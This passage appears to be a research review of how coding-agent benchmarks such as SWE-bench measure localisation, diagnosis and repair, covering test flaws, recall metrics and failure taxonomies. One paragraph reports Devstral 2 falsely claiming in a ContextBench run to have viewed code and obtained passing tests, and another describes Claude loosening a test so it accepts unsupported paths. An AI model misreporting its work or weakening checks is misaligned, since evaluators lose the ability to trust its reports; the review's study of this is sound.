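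How strongly a pass suggests recall depends on how easily an agent could guess the missing detail. Some agents would choose `get_annotation` unaided because it is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation. Few would write a whole sentence of a warning word for word, or return "0-0-0" for an impossible date, unless they found a clue in the code. Aggarwal and Hu suggest an experiment that could show whether a model recalled the detail or worked it out. Researchers would ask models for the detail with and without access to the repository, and compare models released at different times. If a model can supply the detail from the issue alone, and older models cannot, memory is the likely source.

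### Repairing the tasks

Designers can repair an overspecified task by loosening its tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, describes one whose original tests required a program to convert text from one storage format to another, although its instructions did not ask for this. Three patches by Claude Opus left the text as it was and failed. The same patches passed after the repair, although the agent's knowledge had not changed.

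Tests are easy to loosen too far. Aggarwal and Hu describe a pylint test that Claude loosened so much that it accepted any absolute path mentioning pylint. It would therefore accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

The alternative is to keep the test and add the missing detail to the description. Pro's designers tried this from the start, but about a third of the tasks were still flawed. The added detail can also reveal part of the diagnosis. An automated audit of *Longtail-SWE* hid passages in 56 of the 202 descriptions because they hinted at the implementation.

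Two groups have since repaired Pro. Aggarwal and Hu report that they revised 102 of 119 tasks with publicly reported problems for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Dan and colleagues produced SWE-Bench Pro V2, using the rule that a task should state what the tests check but not how to achieve it. This seems the right principle, though a function name that the tests import is hard to classify as either. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on V2 suggests that very few of its tests are impossible for a capable agent to satisfy, although Opus 5 may have satisfied some of them from memory.

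Writing new tasks does not remove the ambiguity either. DeepSWE's designers wrote the prompts for its 113 tasks from scratch and reviewed them. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, searched these tasks for requirements that the reference solution meets but the prompt does not state, and that most models skip even when they pass. It found at least one in 29 tasks (25.7%).

These omissions do not always make an agent fail. In one task, about a log display that can scroll automatically, the prompt allows two readings of the display's initial state. The official tests check that state only with automatic scrolling switched on, where both readings give the same result, so every attempt in the audit passed, though a stricter test would have failed them all. Researchers who add tests to catch wrong patches, as Yu, Cao and colleagues did, therefore risk turning a harmless ambiguity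 into another unstated requirement.

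## Measuring which code the agent found

A pass or a failure depends on much besides task knowledge, so several groups of researchers have tried to measure parts of that knowledge directly. The easiest part to measure is whether the agent found the relevant code. An agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of its rollout, shows which files it opened and which lines it displayed. Researchers compare that code, or a list of relevant code that the agent submits, with a reference, which is the code they have judged relevant to the issue.

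### Precision and recall

Let A be the code the agent found and G the reference code. Two numbers describe how well they match:

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|  and  recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

A ∩ G is the code in both sets, and the vertical bars count the items in a set. Precision is the share of the agent's code that belongs to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the agent found. The items can be files, functions or lines. Matching is easiest with files, because a single line from a file is enough to count the file as found.

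*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from scikit-learn. The function `fowlkes_mallows_score` multiplies two 32-bit integers, and the product overflows when the inputs are large. The reference has 26 lines: lines 850 to 870 of `supervised.py` and lines 245 to 249 of its test file. AutoCodeRover, an agent for locating and repairing faults, returned lines 787 to 859 of `supervised.py`. Ten of those 73 lines are in the reference. The function row below counts each of the two reference ranges as one function.

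| Unit | Returned | In the reference | In both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Functions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Lines | 73 | 26 | 10 | 14% | 38% |

AutoCodeRover's line recall was only 38%, even though it returned the faulty function, including the line that overflows. Of the 16 lines it missed, 11 come after line 859, where the function seems to end, and the other five are in the test file. CoSIL, another system for locating faults, returned the whole of `supervised.py` and four other files, which raised its line recall to 81% but left its precision under 3%.

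### ContextBench: a reference chosen by developers

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages, drawn from four benchmarks that include Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Li and colleagues favoured tasks that few agents had solved and fixes that touch many files or distant parts of a repository. Experienced developers then chose the reference code:

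1. An annotator starts from the gold patch and traces the functions, classes and data that the changed lines depend on, keeping only what someone would need to resolve the issue.
2. GPT-5 sees only this code and writes five patches. If at least one passes the official tests, the code counts as sufficient, and a second annotator removes anything redundant.
3. If all five fail, two more annotators in turn choose the code afresh and repeat the check. If necessary, the three then settle on a final version together.

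Issues took about 40 minutes each on average, and the resulting references average four files and 460 lines. GPT-5's pass shows that the chosen code can be enough for GPT-5, but its training data may have included the project or the fix. Someone new to the project might need more code.

The evaluation program records the code that an agent views. Before submitting its patch, the agent has to list the code it used, and the main scores measure this list. Li and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model a command line, to test four models on 500 of the tasks. Their middle unit, which they call a block, is a function or class definition.

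| Model | File recall | Block recall | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 63.1% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 64.5% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 47.8% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 39.3% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

The models differ much more in the lines they found than in the files. Li and colleagues conclude that language models consistently favour recall over precision, but their figures don't support this for Devstral 2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had higher precision than recall. Part of the difference comes from how much each model read. GPT-5 viewed about 700 lines per task and Devstral 2 about 265.

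Models with higher recall also tended to resolve more tasks. But four models are weak evidence for a link, and a better model probably both searches better and writes better patches. When Li and colleagues kept GPT-5 as the model and changed the scaffold, the pattern mostly disappeared. OpenHands had lower line recall than mini-SWE-agent (47.2% against 60.6%) but resolved slightly more tasks (49.0% against 47.2%).

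Code the agent missed can still explain individual failures. In one issue from Requests, a Python library for web connections, setting a header to `None` sent the word "None" instead of leaving the header out. One agent found the relevant class and read two of its methods, but not its constructor, the function that sets up a new object. According to Li and colleagues, its patch then gave the constructor a kind of input it does not accept, and 26 tests failed. Unlike file recall, function recall can reveal a gap like that.

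Li and colleagues also measured how much of the reference an agent had viewed but left off its final list. The share ranged from 18% for GPT-5 to 44% for Devstral 2. They interpret this as the agent finding relevant code but not using it. The share may partly reflect how a model decides what to list. An agent that reads a helper function and learns that it works correctly has used that code, but might reasonably not list it.

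These results are also getting old. ContextBench's own site lists only the same four models, all from 2025.

### SWE-Explore: a reference taken from successful runs

Zhang and colleagues built the reference for SWE-Explore from the code that successful agents had read. SWE-Explore covers 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten languages, although 547 of the issues are in Python. For each issue, they collected at least two successful rollouts by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program extracted the lines each rollout had displayed and kept only the lines common to all of that issue's rollouts. If one rollout displayed lines 40 to 80 of a file and the other displayed lines 60 to 100, lines 60 to 80 go into the core reference. A language model then restored a few passages outside the overlap that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

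The system under test receives the issue and the repository and returns up to five regions of code, most relevant first, rather than a patch. Each region is a range of lines in one file. To score the ranking, Zhang and colleagues set a line budget, usually 500 lines, and count regions in order until the next one would exceed it. A system that ranks a very large region first can use up the budget before it reaches anything useful.

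As a check on these measures, they tested whether the returned code was enough for a repair. On 150 of the issues, they blanked out everything a system had not returned and gave the rest to a fixed repair agent. The last column of the table shows the resolve rate, averaged over two models that wrote the patches. The first three columns cover all 848 issues. Every agent in the table ran on GPT-5.4.

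| Source of the code | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core reference itself | 92.3% | 95.3% | 100% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54.4% | 78.8% | 58.1% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 64.9% | 19.4% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 15.4% | 59.8% | 48.0% |
| OrcaLoca | 12.9% | 3.3% | 29.5% | 45.3% |
| AweAgent | 68.2% | 14.0% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 14.0% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 26.0% |
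| Random regions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.7% |

The five general-purpose coding agents in the study, which include Codex, Claude Code and AweAgent, had file recall of 64% to 68% but line recall of only 14% to 19%. The gap remained across six models tested in the same scaffold, with file recall ranging from 34% to 66% and line recall from 5% to 19%.

Agents also have trouble finding the right file. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested whether agents find the files they need for their next step. On 27% to 35% of 287 samples, the agents touched none of the reference files.

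Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents find the right area of the code but miss many of the specific passages. The Decoder's report on the study, *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, goes further and describes the reference as the lines that "actually matter". That seems too strong. The core reference averages 1,578 lines per issue, partly because an agent that prints a whole file counts as having read all of it. A developer who answered with five functions of 50 lines each would cover at most 16% of a reference that long. The low line recall is therefore at least partly a result of asking for five regions and comparing them with a very long reference.

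### How much of the code a pass requires

Across all the systems, file recall had a correlation of 0.93 with the repair agent's resolve rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and line recall had a correlation of 0.62. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the order of the systems, line recall had a higher correlation than file recall (0.80 against 0.70). Recall within the first 100 lines had the highest rank correlation, 0.85, which suggests that a little relevant code near the top of the list helps the agent more than broad coverage.

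Much of the correlation comes from the difference between agents and crude methods such as random selection. Among the nine agents alone, the published averages for file recall and resolve rate have a correlation of only about 0.2. OrcaLoca found 13% of the reference files and AweAgent 68%, yet OrcaLoca's regions led to more repairs. The recall figures cover more issues than the repair figures, so the comparison may be inexact. Still, file recall looks like a poor way to choose between two competent agents.

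In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues directly varied how much relevant code the repair agent saw, showing it 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the core regions. In a second version, they replaced the missing regions with random code from outside the core. They ran both versions on 150 easier and 150 harder issues, with GPT-5.4 and the weaker GPT-5.4-mini writing the patches.

On the easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low when half of the regions or fewer were visible, and jumped when that share rose from 50% to 75%. The random code made little difference when at least 75% of the regions were visible. It did the most harm when none of the core was visible, lowering the resolve rate by 7 to 9 points. On the harder issues, the resolve rate varied much less, probably because the models could not solve many of them even with all the code visible.

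The jump suggests that a fix often depends on several regions together. If each fix needed only one particular region, and the visible regions were chosen at random, showing half of them would include the needed one about half the time, and the resolve rate would climb steadily instead of jumping.

A small part of the reference is often enough to resolve an issue if it includes the right places, so an agent does not have to find more than half of the relevant code. The five general agents' answers overlapped only about half of the core regions and contained less than a fifth of the core lines. With these answers, the repair agent still resolved 47.5% of the issues on average, about four-fifths of its rate with the full reference. The partial answers probably worked this well because agents pick the regions that matter most, whereas the experiment apparently removed regions without regard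 to their importance.

Even with all of the reference code, the repair agent failed on 40% of the issues, although at least two earlier rollouts had solved each of them with the whole repository available. Some of these failures may be due to code missing from the reference, and others to mistakes in diagnosing the fault or writing the patch.

At the other extreme, some passes needed almost no located code. Given random regions, the agent still produced a repair in about one attempt in twenty. On the easier issues, it did worse with 25% of the core regions than with none, especially when GPT-5.4 wrote the patches. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the model relies on memory of what it associates with the issue when it sees no code, and a fragment of the real code may distract it. They did not test this explanation, but a pass with no repository code visible must rest largely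 on the issue text and prior knowledge.

### Fixes that use other code

Recall treats the reference as the code an agent ought to find, but many issues have more than one good fix. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares three agents' patches with the gold patches. Of the patches that passed the tests, more than 90% changed the same file as the gold patch, but only about 27% changed the same function. The second figure is surprisingly low for a benchmark of mostly small fixes, and may partly reflect how the study matched functions. Newer models often produce the same fix as one another, though still in a minority of cases. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), the two most similar models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, submitted identical patches on 36% of the SWE-bench tasks that both resolved.

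Li and colleagues checked whether their references depend on the choice of fix. For 82 tasks, they took two or three passing patches and traced the relevant code separately from each. On average, the code shared by two references for the same task made up 95% of the code that appeared in at least one of them. This suggests that small differences in how a fix is written have little effect on the reference. But they chose semantically equivalent patches, which do the same thing with different code, so the check does not cover a fix that solves the problem in another part of the program.

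A reference built from successful runs doesn't depend on a single fix, but it is biased toward the routes that agents usually take. An agent gets no credit under the core reference for tracing the fault through an unusual but informative part of the code. Habits that successful agents share, such as printing a whole file to see one function, also make the reference longer.

The overlap rule also gives great influence to the rollout that read the least. If one agent remembered the published fix and opened only the function it was going to change, the overlap would shrink to that function, and the code that explains the fault would drop out unless the language model restored it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other evidence could support a valid solution, and that their benchmark leaves out issues that no agent in their pool solved.

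Giving more weight to the code that agents changed could improve the measure. *SWE-Touch* (2026) uses a similar overlap method to find the important regions of a task but ranks edited code above code that agents only read. This removes much of the code that agents read incidentally, though it also loses code that an agent needs to read but not change, such as the constructor in the Requests example.

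### Finding code without understanding it

An agent can find the right file from its path alone. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to choose the file that needs changing from 100 candidates. One version saw each file's path and first 50 lines, and the other saw only the path. On SWE-bench Lite, the version that saw code ranked a correct file first for 57.0% of the issues, and the path-only version did so for 55.7%. When the researchers replaced the paths with meaningless identifiers, these rates fell to 39.7% and 0.3%.

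They also swapped the displayed paths of the correct file and one random file, leaving the code where it was. A model with access to the code then ranked the random file first in 63% of the cases it had previously got right. Training the model on shuffled paths reduced this to about 1%.

File names are legitimate evidence, since developers name files after what the files do. But an agent gets the same file recall whether it matches the word "login" in an issue to `auth/login.py` or traces the fault through the code. Stronger models seem less dependent on names. When agents could search the repository and open complete files, disguising the names caused a steep drop for GPT-4.1-mini but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer agents did search for longer when Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised whole repositories, so names may save an agent work even when it can manage without them.

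Even high line-level recall can be easy to achieve. The scikit-learn issue has `fowlkes_mallows_score` in its title and quotes the line that overflows. Searching for either leads directly to the fault, so an agent could get perfect recall on the faulty function without knowing why the multiplication overflows.

An agent can also locate a fault without opening much code. For example, o3 named the right file for most Verified tasks without seeing the repository. In such cases, low recall is a sign of prior knowledge rather than a failure to locate the fault.

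An agent's account of what it read may also be false. In one ContextBench run, Devstral 2 responded to a Django issue with 107 commands in a single reply, which also included statements that it was viewing the first 100 lines of a file, had found the problem, and had passing tests. The scaffold accepts one command at a time and had run none of them, so an evaluator who relied on those statements would credit the model with finding code it had not seen. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had seen benchmark material in training, or that its training did not suit the scaffold's format.

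Even when an agent has opened the relevant code, location scores don't cover the cause of the fault, the required behaviour or the evidence that a fix works. They also do little to distinguish passes from failures. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), Claude Code edited at least one correct file in about 98% of the 116 tasks it passed both with and without permission to run code, and in about 85% of the 58 tasks it failed both times. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies similar measures to failed runs to find out what goes wrong after an agent has reached the right code.

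## Reaching the right code and still failing

A failed run can mean that the agent never found the faulty code, or that it found the code but got the fix wrong. Kim and colleagues built a program called TRAJEVAL to distinguish these cases. They applied it to 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

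### Search, read and edit

TRAJEVAL takes two lists from the gold patch: the files it changes and the functions it changes. The average patch changes 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. The program then goes through the trajectory and calculates how much of each list the agent reached:

search recall = changed files that the agent opened / all changed files

read recall = changed functions that the agent displayed / all changed functions

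edit recall = changed functions that the agent edited / all changed functions

Kim and colleagues then assign each failed rollout to the first stage where its recall is below 0.5. If recall is at least 0.5 at all three stages, they call it an edit-quality failure. Suppose the gold patch changes two functions in one file. An agent that displays both functions but edits neither has an edit recall of 0, so it failed at choosing what to edit. If it edits one of them and the tests still fail, its edit recall is 0.5 and the rollout counts as an edit-quality failure. The table gives the results for GPT-5 in SWE-Agent, a scaffold with special commands for viewing and editing files.

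| Kind of failure | Rule | GPT-5's failures on Verified | GPT-5's failures on PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search recall below 0.5 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Read | Search recall at least 0.5, read recall below 0.5 | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Edit target | Read recall at least 0.5, edit recall below 0.5 | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edit quality | Edit recall at least 0.5 | 68.1% | 31.2% |

On Verified, 60% to 69% of the five more capable models' failures were edit-quality failures, in which the model edited the right functions but submitted a patch that failed. This range held in both SWE-Agent and OpenHands. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* likewise reports that the agent finds the faulty file in most failed runs.

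A run counts as having "edited the right functions" if the agent edited at least half of them. Raising that threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the share in SWE-Agent to between 53% and 59%. Edits count even if the agent later undid them, and in one such run the final patch changes only an unrelated file.

Like other location scores, TRAJEVAL penalises a valid fix made in a different place from the gold patch, but such fixes seem fairly rare on Verified. On 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions. This is hard to reconcile with the 27% match between passing patches and the gold patch's functions in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, so the two studies probably identify functions differently. The 350 tasks are also the easier ones, and harder tasks may allow fixes in more varied places.

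The lists contain only code that the gold patch changes, which is their main limitation as evidence of what an agent knew. A function may crash because another function passes it a bad value, and an agent can get full marks for reading without looking at that other function. When Kim and colleagues added the direct callers and callees of each changed function, along with their files, average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29 and nearly all failures moved into the search group. They kept the narrow lists because an agent does not strictly need every neighbouring file. That is reasonable, but some agents placed in the edit-quality group may have failed because they never read the code that explains the fault.

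The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. On PolyBench, with the same five models and two scaffolds, only 21% to 34% of failures were about edit quality, and most agents failed earlier. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of development work on large software systems, uses fixed rules and a language model's judgments to attribute failures to phases. Finding the code was the largest source of failure for 19 of its 28 agents. This step is perhaps unusually easy on Verified, since models can often identify the faulty file from the issue alone.

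### Telling the agent that it has the right file

Kim and colleagues also tested how much certainty about the location helps. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the gold patch changes, the scaffold inserted a message confirming that the file was relevant. The message appeared on 490 of the 500 Verified tasks and contained nothing about the fault or the fix. GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%.

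An agent can therefore open the right file without knowing it is the right one, and fail the task as a result. But even with its location confirmed on almost every task, GPT-5 still failed 147 tasks, down from 170.

The message depends on the gold patch, so nobody could use it in practice. As a substitute, the researchers confirmed any file that at least three of six other models had opened on the same task. The resolve rate rose by 3.0 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). GPT-5 gained 39 tasks but lost 24 others, probably in part because nearly half of the confirmed files were files the gold patch doesn't change.

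### Coherence collapse

Kim and colleagues sorted all 914 edit-quality failures from SWE-Agent on Verified, including those of the two weaker models, to find out what went wrong after the agent reached the code. They call the largest group (363 failures, or 39.7%) "coherence collapse". In these runs the agent reaches the correct code and often edits it, but the final patch abandons or breaks the agent's earlier progress.

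| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence collapse: repeated edits that never settle | 266 | 29.1% |
| Coherence collapse: a nearly correct edit, later spoiled | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missed edge case | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

A program assigned these labels by measuring how closely the agent's edits resembled the gold patch and counting how often the agent edited the file. A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures by hand, and the two sets of labels matched on the broad category for 90 of them.

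The last row and the "wrong function" row are odd because every run in the table is supposed to have edited at least half of the right functions. The text-matching rules may have mislabelled these runs. If the labels are right, the edit-quality group is too large. Removing both rows would lower the group's share of GPT-5's failures from 68% to about 53%, which is still more than any other kind of failure.

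In nearly three-quarters of the runs labeled "coherence collapse" (266 of 363), the agent may never have written anything correct, although the name suggests that it had a good fix and lost it. The program gives a run this label if the agent edited the file at least three times and its edits had little in common with the gold patch. In one such run, GPT-5 knew where the fault was but apparently never knew how to fix it. It had to change how Django interprets two-digit years in dates, and it edited the right lines twice, with the wrong logic both times. Two more edits failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there, and it finally submitted a change to an unrelated file.

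These repeated edits were also much more common in long runs, rising from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest quarter. This could mean agents lose track as a run goes on, or just that an agent without a solution keeps trying.

The 97 runs with a nearly correct edit fit the name better, and such edits were about equally common in short and long runs. In five of these runs, the agent's edit was identical to the gold patch apart from spacing. One of the five comes from Qwen3-32B, which resolved only 14.8% of Verified. Django's `CharField`, which stores text, added a check on maximum length even when no maximum was set. At step 34 the agent made the check conditional, exactly as the developers had. Fourteen steps later it made the same fix again by replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a line that sets another property of the field. The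 patch it submitted contained no working change to Django.

Kim and colleagues put the five intermediate edits through the official grading, and all five passed, so an agent can write a complete, correct fix and still score zero. These five runs make up only 0.5% of the 914 failures, and 0.3% of all the failures the researchers classified in this scaffold. The runs also don't prove that the agents understood the faults. A model could write an exact copy of the published fix from memory, and an agent that goes on to rewrite a correct fix may not have known that it was correct.

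*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) gives a better idea of how often agents lose a passing patch. The study saved the patch after every step and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. Among rollouts that had a passing patch at some point, 1% to 8% ended with a failing one, depending on the model and benchmark, with 4% for GPT-6 Luna on Verified. For the two models with the fullest results, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, these losses accounted for roughly 1% to 8% of all failures. Coherence collapse makes up a much larger share of all classified failures in SWE-Agent, 22.6%, probably because most runs with that label never contained a passing patch.

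Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds freeze an edit once it passes the tests. But in a real run, the agent doesn't have the fail-to-pass tests and would have to rely on tests that may accept a wrong patch. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines a related rule, submitting the last patch that passed, and withdrew some of its claimed gains after the tests were corrected.

### From the place to the cause

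TRAJEVAL has no stage for diagnosis. An agent that edits the right function but misunderstands the fault gets the same three scores as one that understands the fault but makes a typo. To tell them apart, someone has to compare what the agent was trying to do with the actual fault.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, did this for a small set of tasks. They started from 9,374 public trajectories in which 19 agents attempted the 500 Verified tasks. Fifty-five tasks went unsolved, and 12 of those should have been simple. The gold patch for each changes at most ten lines in one file, and OpenAI's annotators had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour.

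Mehtiyev and Assunção then read the best agents' trajectories on these 12 tasks. The agent had found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. According to them, in ten of the 12 tasks the agent worked at the wrong level of the program, usually by treating the symptom instead of the cause, or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In another it abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in the last it lacked specialist knowledge of TeX, a typesetting language.

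Their main example is the task matplotlib-23476. A figure in Matplotlib has a resolution, measured in dots per inch (DPI). On high-resolution Mac screens, Matplotlib doubles this number for display and keeps the user's value in the attribute `_original_dpi`. Python programs can use pickle to save an object and load it later. When a user pickled a figure, the method `__getstate__` stored the doubled number. Loading the figure doubled it again, so 200 became 400, then 800, and so on.

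The developers fixed this with three lines that restore the original value just before saving. The best agent took 61 steps. It found `figure.py`, the file containing `__getstate__`, and worked out that the display code was doubling the resolution. It then edited four other files to stop the doubling, and the hidden tests failed.

This agent had much of the task knowledge. It knew the user wanted a figure whose resolution stays the same after loading, and it knew where the larger number came from. But a maintainer would probably say that it explained the symptom correctly and missed the cause. The doubling is deliberate because the screen needs it. The fault is that the temporary display value ends up in the saved file.

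Some of the ten cases are less clear. In one Django task, the agent applied the fix that the issue suggested, whereas the developers redesigned the code. In a SymPy task, the agent's fix was more general than the developers'. A reasonable engineer might have made either choice. The sample also consists of tasks that every agent failed, and tests that reject sound solutions are likely to be found among such tasks. The 12 tasks had about twice as many fail-to-pass tests on average as equally simple tasks that every agent solved (2.42 against 1.24). A fix at a different level from the gold patch therefore does not always mean that the agent misunderstood the fault.

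Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that larger models may not be enough to close this "architectural reasoning gap", but that now looks too pessimistic, at least for the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 leaves only about 20 Verified tasks unresolved, so it must have solved at least about 35 of the 55 that all 19 agents failed, though it may have memorized some of the fixes.

Some agents also find the right file but fail for simpler reasons. On a Django task with a one-line fix, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 took 37 and 36 actions in the same scaffold. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it. GPT-4 found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors and it never ran the project's tests. It is hard to tell from a run like GPT-4's whether the model had diagnosed the fault.

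The length of a run is no better a guide. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6). Across tasks, each of the 19 agents took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, but agents also take longer on harder tasks, so the extra steps don't necessarily indicate confusion.

### False beliefs behind wrong patches

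Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, looked for misunderstandings in the agents' written reasoning. They ran four open models on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and kept the reasoning each model wrote before every action. They used a separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to pick out the statements about the task that evidence could confirm or refute, about 191 per rollout. In further runs, the same model checked these statements against the original code, the task description and library documentation, without seeing the agent's patch or the test results.

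At least 9.6% of the statements were false. The models were wrong less often about what the task required (5.5%) than about how the existing code behaved (13.5%) or whether a proposed fix would work (14.7%). In one run, on a task involving numbered email fields, the model stated that the code already handled all of them, when it handled only the first two. The agent worked sensibly from that belief and submitted a wrong patch.

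The researchers then manually traced the defects in the 188 failing patches to the agent's reasoning and found a false statement behind a defect in 127 of them, about two-thirds. To test the link, they replayed the run and corrected the statement just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then repaired that defect in 89.0% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with the gold patch because the researchers changed the statement and observed what the agent did. It is still imperfect, since a correction at that moment also shows the agent where to look.

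Correcting all of these statements rescued only 11.7% of the failed tasks, mostly because the patches had other defects too. False statements also appeared in 96.7% of the successful rollouts, where the agent often noticed the mistake later or wrote a patch that did not depend on it. In failed runs, only about one in 26 false statements led to a defect, so explaining a failure requires finding the particular belief that the patch relied on.

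### Finding a fault that nobody has reported

On SWE-bench, a user has already noticed and described the problem. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out that description. Its 200 tasks are based on real bugs in 200 open-source web applications. The agent gets the code, the running application and a request that names only an area, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." It has to discover the bug by using the application.

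They divided each rollout into five stages, where reaching one stage requires all the earlier ones. The figures are averages over 14 agents.

| Stage | Who decides | Share of rollouts | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty feature | Language model reading the trajectory | 75.4% | |
| Identifies the faulty behaviour | Language model reading the trajectory | 50.0% | 66% |
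| Diagnoses the cause | Language model reading the trajectory | 43.8% | 88% |
| Passes the target test | Test in a browser | 41.0% | 94% |
| Also keeps nearby features working | Test in a browser | 40.8% | Over 99% |

The largest drop-off comes between reaching the feature and recognising that something is wrong with it. In Focalboard, a project-management tool, a board that one user shares with another should appear in the second user's sidebar, but it doesn't. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that all saw the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intentional, because the project's existing tests did not expect the sidebar to change. The last two agents saw the failure but did not know what the program should have done.

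Other agents recognised the failure but misidentified its cause. In the search engine SearXNG, suggestions displayed the character "&" incorrectly. GLM 5.3 Flash attributed this to the way the browser encodes search queries, when the cause was in how the server prepares text for a web page.

In *SWEeper-Bench*, agents that had diagnosed the cause of a bug passed the target test 94% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that most failures on Verified happen after the agent has reached and edited the right code. They count misdiagnosis as an edit-quality failure, so the two results are compatible if many of those agents had found the right code but not the cause of the bug. *SWEeper-Bench* also tested newer agents, and its bugs may be easier to fix once found. The Focalboard fix, for example, is a single function call.

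The reliability of the middle of the table depends on the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which decided the first three stages using a description based on the developers' fix. It could credit only what appeared in the trajectory, so an agent that understood the cause without stating it may have lost credit. The judge may also have given credit to an agent that mentioned the right cause among several guesses.

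Across all 15 agents in the main results, an average of about 48% of rollouts passed the target test, but only 41.0% passed it after clearing every earlier stage. About 7% of rollouts therefore seem to have fixed the bug without, in the judge's view, identifying it and its cause. An agent might do this by rewriting the faulty code while fixing something else, or the judge may have missed its diagnosis. Taken at face value, these figures would put s, the pass rate with the knowledge, at about 0.94 and g, the pass rate without it, at about 0.12. The guess rate g could well be higher on SWE-bench, because its issues describe what to fix.

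Yao and colleagues measured the value of that information by giving five agents a description of the bug. The agents' pass rates, which had ranged from 35.0% to 51.5%, rose to about 96%. They conclude that the difficulty is finding bugs, not fixing them. This is probably right, but the description for Focalboard also reveals much of the diagnosis. It includes an instruction to make sharing put the board in the new member's "default sidebar category", which is the step the faulty code omits.

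### What a failed run got right

All of these failures score zero, however close the agent came. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) examines how close one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, came on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. The model passed 30 tasks and failed 83. The median failed run passed 86% of the target tests, which check the requested feature, and 59% of failed runs passed at least 80% of them. In 84% of failed runs, the model broke nothing that had worked before.

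One task was to add a feature to the web framework FastAPI, with 20 listed requirements. One requirement was a component with two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The agent built nearly the whole feature and wrote both functions, but placed them outside the component. It passed 121 of 137 target tests, and the other 16 all failed because they called the functions as methods of the component. The resolve rate counts this run as a failure, the same as a run that produced nothing.

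An obvious alternative is to give partial credit. For training, Mehta and colleagues used the score

partial score = share of target tests passed, or 0 if any existing behaviour breaks

An agent that passes three of 12 target tests and breaks nothing gets 0.25. This score gives more information than a pass or a fail, but an agent that scores 0.86 probably doesn't have 86% of the task knowledge.

Mehta and colleagues write that "A test fraction is not a requirement fraction." In the FastAPI case, the agent missed one requirement in 20, or 5%, but failed 12% of the tests, only because the test's author had written 16 tests that used those methods. Another task asked for default values in two forms of function definition, `func (a = 1)` and `func f(a = 1)`. The agent handled only the first and failed both hidden test suites.

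An agent can also get a high partial score while misunderstanding the difficult part of a feature. Many of the target tests may check routine parts that any competent agent would get right, while only one or two check the difficult part.

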